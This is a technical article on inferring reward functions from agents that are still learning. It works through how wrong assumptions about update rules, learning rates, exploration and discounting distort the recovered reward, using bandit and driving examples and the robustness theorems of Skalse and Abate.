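# Inferring rewards from a learning agent when the assumed learning rule is wrong

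## Background: inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A reward is a numerical score for each situation and action, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Most inverse methods assume that the agent has finished learning, so that its behaviour is optimal or at least settled. In a smaller group of methods, the observer watches the agent (the learner) while it is still improving and treats the improvement as evidence about the reward. These methods need an assumption about how the learner learns, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward.

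*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who uses a film service without yet knowing which films they like. They try several genres before settling on thrillers, while the service tries to infer their taste from their choices. Suppose there are three genres, and the viewer's average enjoyment would be 3 for thrillers, 2 for comedies and 0 for documentaries. Those numbers are the reward. The viewer's policy is the probability that they pick each genre. A problem like this, where the same options are available every time and each has an uncertain payoff, is called a multi-armed bandit, and each option is called an arm.

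A long film tonight leaves the viewer tired tomorrow. A Markov decision process can model this effect using states s (rested, tired), actions a, a reward R(s,a), probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state. The action-value Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy.

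People do not pick their favourite every time, so most models let the probability of an option rise smoothly with its value. The usual form is the softmax, or Boltzmann, rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. (Many papers use the inverse, β = 1/τ.) With τ = 1, a viewer who knows their own taste picks thrillers about 71% of the time, comedies 26% and documentaries just under 4%. As τ falls towards zero the viewer watches thrillers every night.

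### What finished behaviour hides

If the viewer has settled on thrillers and watches nothing else, rewards of 3, 2 and 0 explain this, but so do 3, 2.9 and 2.8, or 3, −50 and −50. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from a Learner* that even a reward of zero for everything explains it, since every policy is then optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set of rewards that fit an optimal agent, which includes the useless constant reward. Bandits are an especially bad case because the finished behaviour doesn't show how much worse the other arms are, only that they are worse.

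Softmax noise helps somewhat, because an observer who knows τ can compute the difference in value between two actions as τ·log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)). This makes the rare comedy night informative. But these are differences in long-run value, and the observer wants rewards. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards but only |S|(|A|−1) independent choice probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the problem in both economics and computer science, describes the map from rewards to choice probabilities as having no inverse without further restrictions.

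Suppose the observer also saw the earlier months. The viewer tried two documentaries and never went back, but watched a dozen comedies before drifting away from them, so comedies must have come close to the viewer's favourite genre. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea for bandits, where the time at which a learner abandons an arm is evidence of how bad the arm is. For standard bandit algorithms, the number of times the learner tries an inferior arm over T rounds grows like (log T)/Δ², where Δ is the gap to the best arm, so the learner needs roughly four times as many tries to drop an arm when the gap is half as large.

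Mistakes also take the learner into situations that an expert never reaches. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use the example of a driver practising on a new circuit. An expert's laps may cover only a small part of the possible situations, and an observer who has seen only those laps doesn't know what to do in the rest. A novice gets into trouble and then drives differently, so the observer learns what to avoid.

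*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives a clear example of how an agent can reveal more about its preferences while it is still learning. The agent chooses between two actions. One usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. At ε = 0.5 the action doesn't affect which fruit the agent gets, so an agent that knows the odds chooses at random, and an observer learns nothing about its preference. An agent that doesn't know the odds reveals its preference, because it leans towards repeating an action that gave it the fruit it likes and switching after one that didn't. For small ε, however, the agent that had finished learning was more informative.

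### Inverting the learning step

The idea dates back to the start of the field, when Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asked whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted by Guo and colleagues). Most later work nevertheless assumed a fixed, nearly optimal agent. Jacq and colleagues returned to the question in 2019 and named the setting "Learning from a Learner". In their example, Alice, who is Japanese, learns a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob speaks only French, so he can't follow their conversation, but he watches Alice's strategy improve. They ask whether Bob can deduce the rules of the game and end up playing better than either of them.

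Put formally, the learner applies a map at every step: reward, present policy and experience go in, and the next policy comes out. It is useful to split the map in two, roughly as Giles and Chan do. Let Q_t stand for the learner's value estimates at step t. Then

Q_{t+1} = L(Q_t, experience_t, R; η) and π_t = F(Q_t).

L is the update rule, η is the learning rate (the size of each update), and F determines how the agent turns estimates into choices, including how it explores. The observer sees the policies, or a sample of choices from them, and solves for the reward R. To do that, it has to assume its own versions of L, η and F.

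How hard this is depends on what else the observer can see, and the literature has three main cases:

- **Policy parameters.** The observer reads off the learner's exact policy at each step. Ramponi and colleagues begin here, and also hand the observer the learning rates. It is a convenient starting point for theorems and describes no human learner.
- **Actions only.** The observer of Guo and colleagues sees which arm the learner pulled in each round and never what it paid.
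- **Actions and outcomes.** The observer also sees what each action led to (which fruit, which next state), though not how much the learner liked it. It can then go through the candidate rewards one at a time, fill in what the learner would have felt under each, replay the learning, and check which candidate best predicts the next choices. Giles and Chan's method works this way.

When the observer cannot see the agent's policies, it must first estimate each one from a batch of behaviour. Jacq and colleagues gave their observer 1,000 state–action pairs per policy in a small grid world. Estimation errors add to any error in the learning model.

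### Three ways to get the learner wrong

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Rawat and Rust describe, shows where an observer can go wrong. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the learner sets

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η_t [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. The term in brackets is the surprise, meaning how much better or worse things went than the learner had estimated.

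A **wrong update rule** means that the observer assumes the wrong form for this equation. The learner might wait until the end of an episode and use the rewards it collected instead of its estimate of the next state's value. Or it might keep no value table and adjust its policy's parameters by gradient ascent on expected return, as Ramponi and colleagues assume. Jacq and colleagues assume soft policy improvement, in which the learner computes the action-values of its current policy and replaces that policy in one step with the softmax of those values.

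With a **wrong learning rate or schedule**, the observer assumes the right form of update but the wrong step size. Some learners keep η constant, so recent experience always weighs most. Giles and Chan's learners use η = 1/(N+1), where N counts earlier visits, so their steps shrink as experience accumulates. Suppose such a viewer watches a twentieth comedy and hates it. Their estimate hardly moves, because η is 1/20. An observer who assumes a constant η of 0.3 will infer that the disappointment was a sixth of its real size.

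A **wrong exploration scheme** concerns F. The Q-learning equation doesn't specify how the learner picks its actions, so two learners with identical estimates can behave quite differently. An ε-greedy learner takes the option it currently thinks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Suppose the film viewer has learned their taste and chooses this way with ε = 0.1. They watch thrillers 90% of the time and the other two genres 5% each. An observer who assumes softmax choice with τ = 1 concludes that comedies and documentaries both lie about 2.9 below thrillers, and so misses the viewer's preference for comedies, which are truly 1 below thrillers, over documentaries, which are 3 below.

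Softmax choice can be read as either exploration or error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that it models an inability to optimise perfectly, and that it could pass for a model of exploration only if the randomness faded over time. An observer therefore has to decide whether odd choices are experiments or mistakes. The agent's behaviour is often not enough to decide this, or even to tell whether the learning model or the reward is wrong.

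### Differences that do no harm

Some differences between the true and recovered rewards don't change what the agent should do, so counting them as errors would be unfair.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy. A softmax chooser keeps the same choice probabilities only if its temperature τ is multiplied by that number too, because the formula depends only on the ratio Q/τ. An observer that assumes the wrong τ but is otherwise right about the values will therefore get only the scale of the reward wrong. Adding a constant to every reward also does not change the best policy in a bandit, or in a longer problem where the agent cannot affect the length of the episode.

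The less obvious case is potential shaping. Choose any function h of the state and replace the reward by

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E averages over the next state s′. The agent now gets a bonus for entering a state with high h and pays it back on leaving. Along any path the bonuses and repayments cancel, and all that survives is −h(s₀), which depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. So the ranking of policies is the same under R′ as under R. Rawat and Rust add an important limit: the cancellation relies on the transition probabilities inside E. If the environment changes, an agent trained on R′ may behave differently from one trained on R.

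These results apply to agents that have finished learning. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every soft policy improvement step unchanged, so watching an agent that learns this way in a single environment can never remove the ambiguity. But Giles and Chan built four shaped rewards that all lead to the same settled softmax policy, and tested a learner that starts with all its estimates at zero and updates them from the rewards it collects. With β = 5, the observer's probability for the true reward went to 1 over 500 episodes, while observing the settled agent gave no information about which reward was true. The remaining ambiguities therefore depend on the update rule, and an observer that assumes the wrong rule may wrongly conclude that it has resolved one.

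### Measuring the damage

The strictest measure is the distance between the true and recovered rewards. Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R = ω·φ(s,a), so the observer only has to find the weights ω. Ramponi and colleagues normalise the true and recovered weights and take the norm of their difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare whole reward functions, after fixing the sum over actions so that an added constant cannot inflate the error. Giles and Chan's experiments use a short list of candidate rewards, and the equivalent measure there is the probability that the observer gives to the true one.

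Recovering only the order of preference is a weaker requirement. The recovered reward must rank the options correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between them can be wrong. This can be easy in a bandit. Guo and colleagues note that one can rank the arms by counting how often the learner pulled each one, but the counts alone do not give the values.

The third measure is the true score, which is how well a fresh agent trained on the recovered reward does under the true reward. Jacq and colleagues judge their method this way. In their grid world, the learner's policy scored 0.72 after one improvement step, and an agent trained on the reward recovered from that single step scored 5.68, the maximum possible. The observer worked under ideal conditions, including access to exact policies and the correct update rule. This measure also suits the many users who want a system that does the task well.

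In a bandit, the true score depends only on which option ranks first, so it can be perfect even when the rest of the recovered reward is wrong. Suppose the service recovers 3 for thrillers, 0 for comedies and 2 for documentaries. It will recommend thrillers and get a perfect score, even though it has the other two genres in the wrong order. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer that puts all the reward on the learner's last action will get almost as good a true score as the learner. But if the learner only ever plays one action, that observer cannot tell a reward that favours the action from one that is equal everywhere, and its error, measured by distance, may never shrink.

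The gap between the measures matters when circumstances change. If the thrillers leave the catalogue, the service with the perfect score will recommend documentaries (viewer enjoyment 0) over comedies (viewer enjoyment 2).

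## How a wrong update rule or learning rate changes the recovered reward

Two published methods recover a reward from policy changes by algebra alone. Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements, and Ramponi and colleagues assume that it uses gradient ascent on its expected return. Each assumption leads to an explicit formula for the reward, so putting a different learner's policies into the formula shows how a wrong assumption changes the result. The numerical mismatches below follow from the published formulas, but neither paper reports them.

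### Inverting soft policy improvement

In the first method, the learner's payoff at every step is the reward R(s,a) plus τ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Suppose the learner currently follows a policy π₁. The value of an action is then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′) − τ ln π₁(a′|s′)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and E averages over the next state s′ and over the next action a′ that π₁ would take there. A soft policy improvement replaces π₁ with the softmax of these values,

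π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one.

To go backwards, take logarithms and multiply by τ:

τ ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − h(s), with h(s) = τ ln Z(s).

The new policy therefore reveals the action-values of the old one, except for an amount h(s) that is the same for every action in a state. Jacq and colleagues prove that subtracting h(s) from the action-values has the same effect as shaping the reward with h as the potential. So τ ln π₂ is the value function of π₁ for the shaped reward R̄(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s), and it must satisfy the same equation as Q:

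τ ln π₂(a|s) = R̄(s,a) + γ E[τ ln π₂(a′|s′) − τ ln π₁(a′|s′)].

The observer knows everything here except R̄. The average of ln π₁ − ln π₂ over actions from π₁ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they agree and grows as they separate. Solving for R̄ gives the inversion formula:

R̄(s,a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) + τγ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))].

The method recovers the correct reward differences for the film viewer, whose true enjoyment is 3 for thrillers, 2 for comedies and 0 for documentaries. With τ = 1, one soft improvement gives the viewer log-probabilities of −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, whatever their previous habits. The KL term adds the same constant to all three, so the recovered reward for thrillers is 1 higher than for comedies and 3 higher than for documentaries.

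A single improvement step is enough, but the observer must know both policies exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and τ. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can also remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant. The potential h changes with each improvement, so Jacq and colleagues give each step its own shaping function when they fit one reward to a series of steps.

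The learner must also know the exact action-values of its current policy and move all the way to their softmax in one step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue more generally that a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to estimate its values perfectly, which is a poor description of a person with limited abilities. If the viewer's estimates are wrong, the formula returns those estimates, so someone whose first three documentaries happened to be superb will seem to love documentaries.

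### A wrong temperature

Both terms of the formula contain τ as a factor, so an observer that assumes τ′ when the true temperature is τ recovers (τ′/τ)R̄, the correct shaped reward at the wrong scale. In their simulations, Jacq and colleagues set the observer's temperature to 0.7 while their soft learners used 0.3, so by the formula the recovered rewards should be about 2.3 times too large. This doesn't change the best policy, but a new agent trained on the recovered reward with an entropy bonus of 0.3 will behave as if its temperature were about 0.13 and will explore less than the original learner.

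The same rescaling holds for experts that have finished learning, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the rescaled reward must still be within the range of rewards the observer considers. Explaining an almost deterministic expert would require a very large reward, and the paper's framework does not cover fully deterministic experts.

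All this assumes a constant temperature. If the learner's choices become less random over time while the observer holds τ fixed, the observer recovers a reward on a different scale at each step. In a bandit, this doesn't change the order of the arms, because averaging rescaled copies of a reward gives another rescaled copy. In a longer problem, the learner may visit some states mostly early, when its choices are noisy, and the observer will tend to underestimate how much those states matter.

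### Old habits that look like preferences

Suppose a slow learner chooses between two arms using a softmax over one score per arm, and updates the scores by gradient ascent. Arm 2's true reward is higher by 1, but the learner's starting policy, (0.90, 0.10), strongly favors arm 1. One update moves the policy to (0.88, 0.12), which requires a learning rate of about 1.14.

An observer that assumes soft policy improvement puts these numbers into the formula. There is only one state, so the KL term adds the same amount to both arms (about 0.002τγ) and cancels when they are compared. The inferred reward for arm 1 is then higher than that for arm 2 by τ ln 0.88 − τ ln 0.12, or about 1.99τ. The observer concludes that the learner much prefers arm 1, even though the learner has just moved towards arm 2.

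This happens because π₁ enters the formula only through the KL term. In a bandit, the observer therefore ignores the direction of change and treats π₂ as a finished softmax policy. A real soft improver would have dropped its old habit in one step, so any preference left in π₂ would come from the reward. The gradient learner keeps most of its old habit, which the observer then attributes to the reward.

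Watching for longer doesn't necessarily correct the error. If this learner carries on at the same rate, its probability of pulling arm 2 goes from 0.12 to 0.15, 0.19, 0.25, 0.33, 0.45 and 0.59. An observer that inverts one step at a time ranks the arms wrongly on the first six steps and correctly on the seventh. An observer that fits a single reward to all seven steps by the least-squares method of Jacq and colleagues, with plenty of data from each policy, effectively takes a weighted average of the seven one-step estimates, and still gives arm 1 the higher reward by about 0.7τ.

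The error lasts longer when the learner is slower. If each step takes the learner only a fraction λ of the way to the soft improvement, measured in log-probabilities, then in a bandit the recovered reward gap between the arms is λ times the true gap plus (1 − λ) times the gap implied by the old policy. With λ = 0.5, the same starting habit and a true gap of τ in favour of arm 2, the first step still gives a gap of 0.6τ in favour of arm 1, but the second gives the right sign.

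The error also depends on the learner's initial policy. If the learner starts by pulling every arm equally often, it has no initial preference to distort the recovered reward. The first gradient step then changes each arm's score in proportion to its reward, up to an additive constant, so the soft-improvement formula returns the right reward on the wrong scale. A test that starts from a uniform policy can therefore miss this problem.

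### Inverting a gradient step

Ramponi and colleagues work from the change in the policy. With the reward as the weighted sum of features ω·φ(s,a), they let ψ(θ) be the expected discounted total of each feature when the learner follows the policy with parameters θ. The expected return is then ω·ψ(θ). Its gradient is J_t ω, where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of ψ at step t, with one row per policy parameter and one column per feature. The learner updates by

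θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t J_t ω.

The observer sees the parameter changes Δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t and looks for the weights that best explain them, minimising the sum over t of ‖Δ_t − η_t J_t ω‖². This is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω̂ = (Σ η_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ (Σ η_t J_tᵀΔ_t).

The inverse exists if the observed steps together carry information about every feature. Ramponi and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the sum of the η_t J_t to have full rank. If the sum lacks full rank, they add a penalty on large weights, which still gives a closed-form answer.

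For the slow learner with two arms, the gradient observer correctly infers that arm 2 has the higher reward. The step changed the log-odds by 0.205 towards arm 2, and dividing by 2η × 0.9 × 0.1 gives a reward gap of about 1.14/η, which is 1 with the true η.

Ramponi and colleagues defend their assumption that the learner follows gradients by pointing out that many successful algorithms do, and that some evidence suggests humans learn in a similar way. They object to requiring every new policy to be better than the last, because people make mistakes and sometimes get worse. A gradient step of finite size can lower the learner's return, and their method allows for that.

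But a gradient observer watching a soft improver can recover a reward gap with the wrong sign. Suppose the habit is reversed, so that the learner begins at (0.10, 0.90), and arm 2 is better by exactly τ. A soft improvement takes the learner to (0.27, 0.73), because under the entropy bonus an advantage of τ is too small to justify the original preference for arm 2. The gradient observer takes this move as evidence that arm 1 is better by about 6.7/η, when the learner was only becoming more random.

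Even with the right update rule, the observer usually has to estimate J_t from a sample of the learner's behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues prove an error bound for this case that has two parts. The first shrinks as the observer sees more learning steps, while the second shrinks only with more trajectories per policy. In their experiments, the second part did little harm. The bound assumes that the gradient rule and the learning rates are correct. When they are wrong, the observer recovers the wrong ω̂ even with perfect estimates of J_t.

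### Wrong rates and wrong schedules

Let the observer assume rates a_t when the true rates are η_t. Substituting the true update into the least-squares formula gives

ω̂ = (Σ a_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ (Σ a_t η_t J_tᵀJ_t) ω.

If the observer is wrong by the same factor at every step, so that η_t = c·a_t, the matrices cancel and ω̂ = cω. For example, an observer that assumes twice the true learning rate recovers weights that are half their true size but in the right proportions. Any rate error has the same effect when the observer uses only one step, because only one rate is involved.

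Assuming the wrong learning-rate schedule distorts the recovered reward more. Suppose a learner driver practises smooth braking on Monday and keeping to the lane on Tuesday, and their learning rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 between the two days. Monday's step carries information only about the reward weight on braking, and Tuesday's only about the weight on lane keeping. Each step equals that day's learning rate times the weight. The true weights are 1 for braking and 1.5 for lane keeping, so the driver cares more about the lane. The observer assumes a rate of 0.10 on both days.

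| | Monday: braking | Tuesday: lane |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1.5 |
| True rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Parameter change | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Assumed rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recovered weight | 1 | 0.75 |

The observer concludes that the driver cares more about braking. Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them, which would remove an error of scale, but here the proportions are wrong. The normalised vectors are about 0.34 apart, on a scale where opposite vectors are 2 apart, so the error looks moderate even though it reverses the order of the weights.

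The observer's model also fits the data perfectly. The assumed rate times the recovered weight equals the observed change on both days, so the residuals are zero and don't reveal the mistake. A third session on braking, at a still lower rate, would reveal it by giving a different weight for the same feature. A version of Ramponi and colleagues' method estimates the rates along with the weights, but with only these two steps, every rate for Tuesday would fit equally well.

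If the learning rate falls over time and the observer assumes it is constant, the observer will underestimate the importance of whatever the learner works on late. Assuming a fall that does not happen leads to an overestimate. In the driver example, the recovered order of the two weights flips once the rate falls below two thirds of its starting value, because two thirds is the ratio of the weights. A wrong schedule still gives the correct proportions when every step carries the same relative information about all the features, because the matrices J_tᵀJ_t are then multiples of one another and again cancel.

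A wrong constant rate is harmless for gradient learners, because their step is proportional to the reward, but it can matter for a learner that keeps value estimates. Such a learner changes each estimate by η times the difference between the reward and the old estimate. Suppose a viewer expects 4 from westerns and 1 from musicals, watches one of each, and gets 1 from the western and 2 from the musical. With η = 0.5, the estimates become 2.5 and 1.5. An observer who knows the softmax temperature can infer from the viewer's choices that the gap between the estimates has fallen from 3 to 1. If the observer assumes a rate η′, the inferred reward for westerns minus that for musicals is 3 − 2/η′. The true rate gives −1, so the viewer enjoys musicals more. An assumed rate of 0.9 gives 0.78 in favour of westerns, and any rate above two thirds gets the order wrong. An observer who assumes too high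 a rate expects the old estimates to have mostly faded, and so mistakes what remains of them for a difference in enjoyment. The same problem arose with the slow two-armed learner.

### Learners that scale their parameters unequally

Many practical learning algorithms follow the gradient but use different step sizes for different parameters. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of its recent magnitude. The update becomes θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η D_t J_t ω, where D_t is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors.

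Suppose each parameter controls one feature and the true weights are again (1, 1.5). If recent gradients have been about 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second, the learner divides by those numbers and moves in proportion to (1, 0.5). An observer that assumes plain gradient ascent takes these values as the weights and ranks the features in the wrong order. This error can arise in a single step with no change in the learning rate, and the fit is again perfect. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by practically the same amount, so the observer would infer weights of equal size whether the true weights were (1, 1.5) or (1, 100).

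If the policy has more parameters than the reward has features, the observer has some chance of noticing the wrong assumption, because unequal scaling will usually produce parameter changes that no choice of reward weights explains exactly. The observer needs accurate estimates of the policies to distinguish this misfit from sampling noise.

### When a wrong model is harmless

Some of these errors change only the scale of the reward and others reverse its order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way of telling them apart. Let f be the observer's model, a function that takes a reward and returns the behaviour it would produce, and let g be the process that really produces the behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees g(R*) and returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). They call f robust to misspecification with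 g when four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- g never produces behaviour that f could not have produced from some reward;
- f would recover the reward up to equivalence if it were the true process;
- f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The second condition is needed because an algorithm could respond in any way to behaviour that is impossible under its own model. The third excludes cases where g happens to produce none of the behaviour that is ambiguous under f.

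One of their lemmas reduces the definition to a simple test. If f meets the third condition, it is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. The real agent must behave exactly as the model predicts for an agent with an equivalent reward. The results below apply this test to the standard models of how an agent behaves once it has finished learning. A soft improver stops changing when it reaches the maximal causal entropy policy.

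| Observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Softmax of the optimal action-values (Boltzmann) | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong temperature, and nothing else |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight, and nothing else |

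The Boltzmann row helps explain the slow learner's case. Boltzmann inference tolerates many deviations from the assumed policy as long as the agent takes the best action most often, which an agent partway through learning may not do. The learner at (0.88, 0.12) still pulls the worse arm most of the time, and it stays outside the tolerated class until its probability of pulling arm 2 exceeds one half. In longer problems, even a true soft improver can fall outside the class, because π₂ ranks actions by the return they would give if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. Assuming less about the learner can avoid these errors, but then less can be recovered about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that no-regret learning alone does not, in general, reveal anything beyond the preferred action in each state.

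Errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that neither is tolerable for any model whose predictions are unaffected by reward changes that preserve the order of policies, which includes all three models in the table. Even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In 2022 they had presumed that it would give one.

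STARC, the distance used to measure the error, removes shaping and other differences that do not affect the order of policies, scales both rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. A value of 0 means the two rewards order all policies identically, 1 means they order them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. In a two-armed bandit, preferring the wrong arm gives an error of 1. By the theorem, if the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, no bound below 0.5 on the error holds for every reward.

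Suppose an agent can go from a start state to a goal either directly or through a middle state. Whatever the original reward, we can add 900 for entering the middle state and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. When the discount factor γ is 0.90, this doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent discounts the later loss to 900 and the two changes cancel. When γ is 0.91, the indirect route has a net loss of 10, which reverses any preference for that route smaller than 10. Larger numbers would reverse larger preferences. Rewards that produce the same behaviour at one discount factor can therefore produce quite different behaviour at another, however close the two factors are.

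Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the floor is either firm or slippery. On the slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move right, straight or diagonal, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the diagonals. Both average 1 for trying to go right on the slippery floor, so behaviour there cannot distinguish them. On the firm floor, going right gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

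### From finished policies to learning trajectories

These theorems concern agents with a single fixed policy, but the framework in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the model map rewards to any kind of data. That data can be a sequence of policies, so the definition and the lemma apply to learning trajectories without changes.

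A soft improver's trajectory depends on the reward and the temperature only through R/τ, and a gradient learner's depends on the weights and a constant learning rate only through ηω. A wrong τ or a wrong constant η therefore only rescales the recovered reward by a positive factor, so it passes the test. The driver's schedule fails the test because the constant-rate model predicts exactly the same trajectory for a driver with weights (1, 0.75), which are not equivalent to (1, 1.5).

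The condition about impossible behaviour is harder to meet with longer trajectories. An observer that assumes soft improvement can find a reward that explains the policies (0.90, 0.10) and (0.88, 0.12). But in a bandit, a soft improver reaches its final policy in one step and stays there, so if a third policy differs from the second, no reward explains all three. The model is then not robust in the formal sense, and the inferred reward depends on how the algorithm handles the conflict. An observer that checks for such conflicts at least gets a warning that its assumed learning rule may be wrong, which an expert's finished policy would not have given.

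The results on discounting and transitions carry over only to some learners, because the proofs need a model that is unaffected by certain changes in the reward. Exact gradient ascent, like soft improvement, is unaffected by shaping, which changes the expected return by an amount that does not depend on the policy and so leaves the gradient unchanged. For these learners, watching the whole trajectory does not protect against a wrong discount factor. Giles and Chan's learners do respond to such changes. One reacts to shaping, and the apple-and-banana learner reacts to differences between single outcomes that an average would hide. The theorems do not establish how much misspecification is tolerable for such learners.

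Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model is robust to arbitrary small errors in the observed policy. The simplest reason is that a very weak preference and its exact opposite produce almost the same behaviour, although the proof also covers rewards of a fixed size. Slow learners pose a similar problem because their policies change little whichever arm they prefer. The gradient learner that prefers arm 2 moves from 0.90 to 0.88 on arm 1, and one with the opposite preference would move to about 0.92. If the observer estimates each policy from 1,000 choices, chance alone will make the learner seem to move the wrong way about 8% of the time, and the observer will then infer the opposite preference even with the right update rule and learning rate.

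These are all worst-case results. By definition, a model fails if the observer could confuse even one pair of rewards, even if the observer would nearly always do well. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and add that restricting the possible rewards may remove such pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set. Ramponi and colleagues use one such restriction by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of given features, since a shaped version of the reward may not be a weighted sum of the same features.

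It also matters which of the compatible rewards a method returns. If the observer uses γ′ in place of γ, the soft-improvement formula gives the correct R̄ plus an extra term,

τ(γ′ − γ) E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))].

This extra term is a spurious bonus (or penalty, if γ′ is too low) for reaching states where the learner has just changed its policy a lot. With τ = 1, a discount factor wrong by 0.05 and a divergence of 0.5, its size is 0.025. For any given learner, it shrinks to zero as γ′ approaches γ. The theorem still holds, for two reasons. First, a learner whose true reward differences are smaller than 0.025 could be misjudged completely. Second, the observed step is equally compatible, under γ′, with rewards that add a huge potential to the recovered one, and a method that returned one of those rewards would be far off even when γ′ was nearly right.

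## What can be recovered under weak or wrong assumptions about exploration

An observer that is unsure how the learner explores can assume only that the learner eventually does well. This is the weakest useful assumption, and it generally lets the observer identify only the best action. The proofs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why.

### Assuming only that the learner does well

A learner's regret is the reward it has lost over T steps compared with always playing the best action. The learner is no-regret if its regret is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and f(T) = √T, a learner may lose up to 100 over 10,000 steps, or an average of 0.01 per step.

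The observer that puts all the reward on the learner's last action nearly matches this. Anyone who acts on its predictions repeats the learner's actions one step late. They lose at most 1 on the first step, when there is nothing to copy, and then what the learner lost, so their total loss is at most 1 + f(T). Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound, |S| + f(T), for problems with |S| states, where the observer repeats the learner's last action in each state.

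An observer that makes a single prediction at the end can pick the action the learner played most as its guess for the best one. With |A| actions, the learner played that action at least T/|A| times, so if its regret is at most f(T), the action is at most |A|·f(T)/T worse than the best. For a viewer who chooses among three genres with √T regret over 10,000 nights, the most-watched genre is within 0.03 of the best. The observer may still confuse two genres that are closer than that.

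The learner that only ever plays one action shows why an observer can't recover the sizes of preferences. Suppose it always plays the first of three actions, and consider the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The learner behaves the same way and has zero regret under both, so the observer must make the same predictions for both. The rewards differ by 2/3 on action 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 1/3 under one of them. This error recurs at every step, so the total grows in proportion to T. Fixing the sum of the rewards doesn't help, since both already add up to 1. The observer can't recover the learner's softmax policy either, because the two rewards imply different policies.

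This learner does well only by luck, since it never tries the other actions and would do badly if one of them were better. Guo and colleagues use the explore-then-commit algorithm to show that even a learner with low regret on every possible bandit need not explore in a way that reveals more about the rewards. This learner pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, which is 464 rounds when T = 10,000, and then stays with the arm that had the highest average. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) on any bandit, but the length of the trial period and the choices within it don't depend on the rewards. A viewer with enjoyments of 3, 2 and 0 and one with 3, 2.9 and 2.8 would sample the genres in the same way, and if both then settled on thrillers, the observer would learn only that thrillers had the highest average in each trial. An observer watching many such viewers with the same taste would learn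 more, because some of them would settle on a close runner-up.

### When the options change from round to round

More can be recovered if the learner faces different options on different occasions. Suppose a viewer picks a thriller over a comedy unless the thriller is more than 40 minutes longer. Each choice reveals only which film the viewer prefers, but together the choices show that the viewer's preference for thrillers over comedies is as strong as their dislike of an extra 40 minutes.

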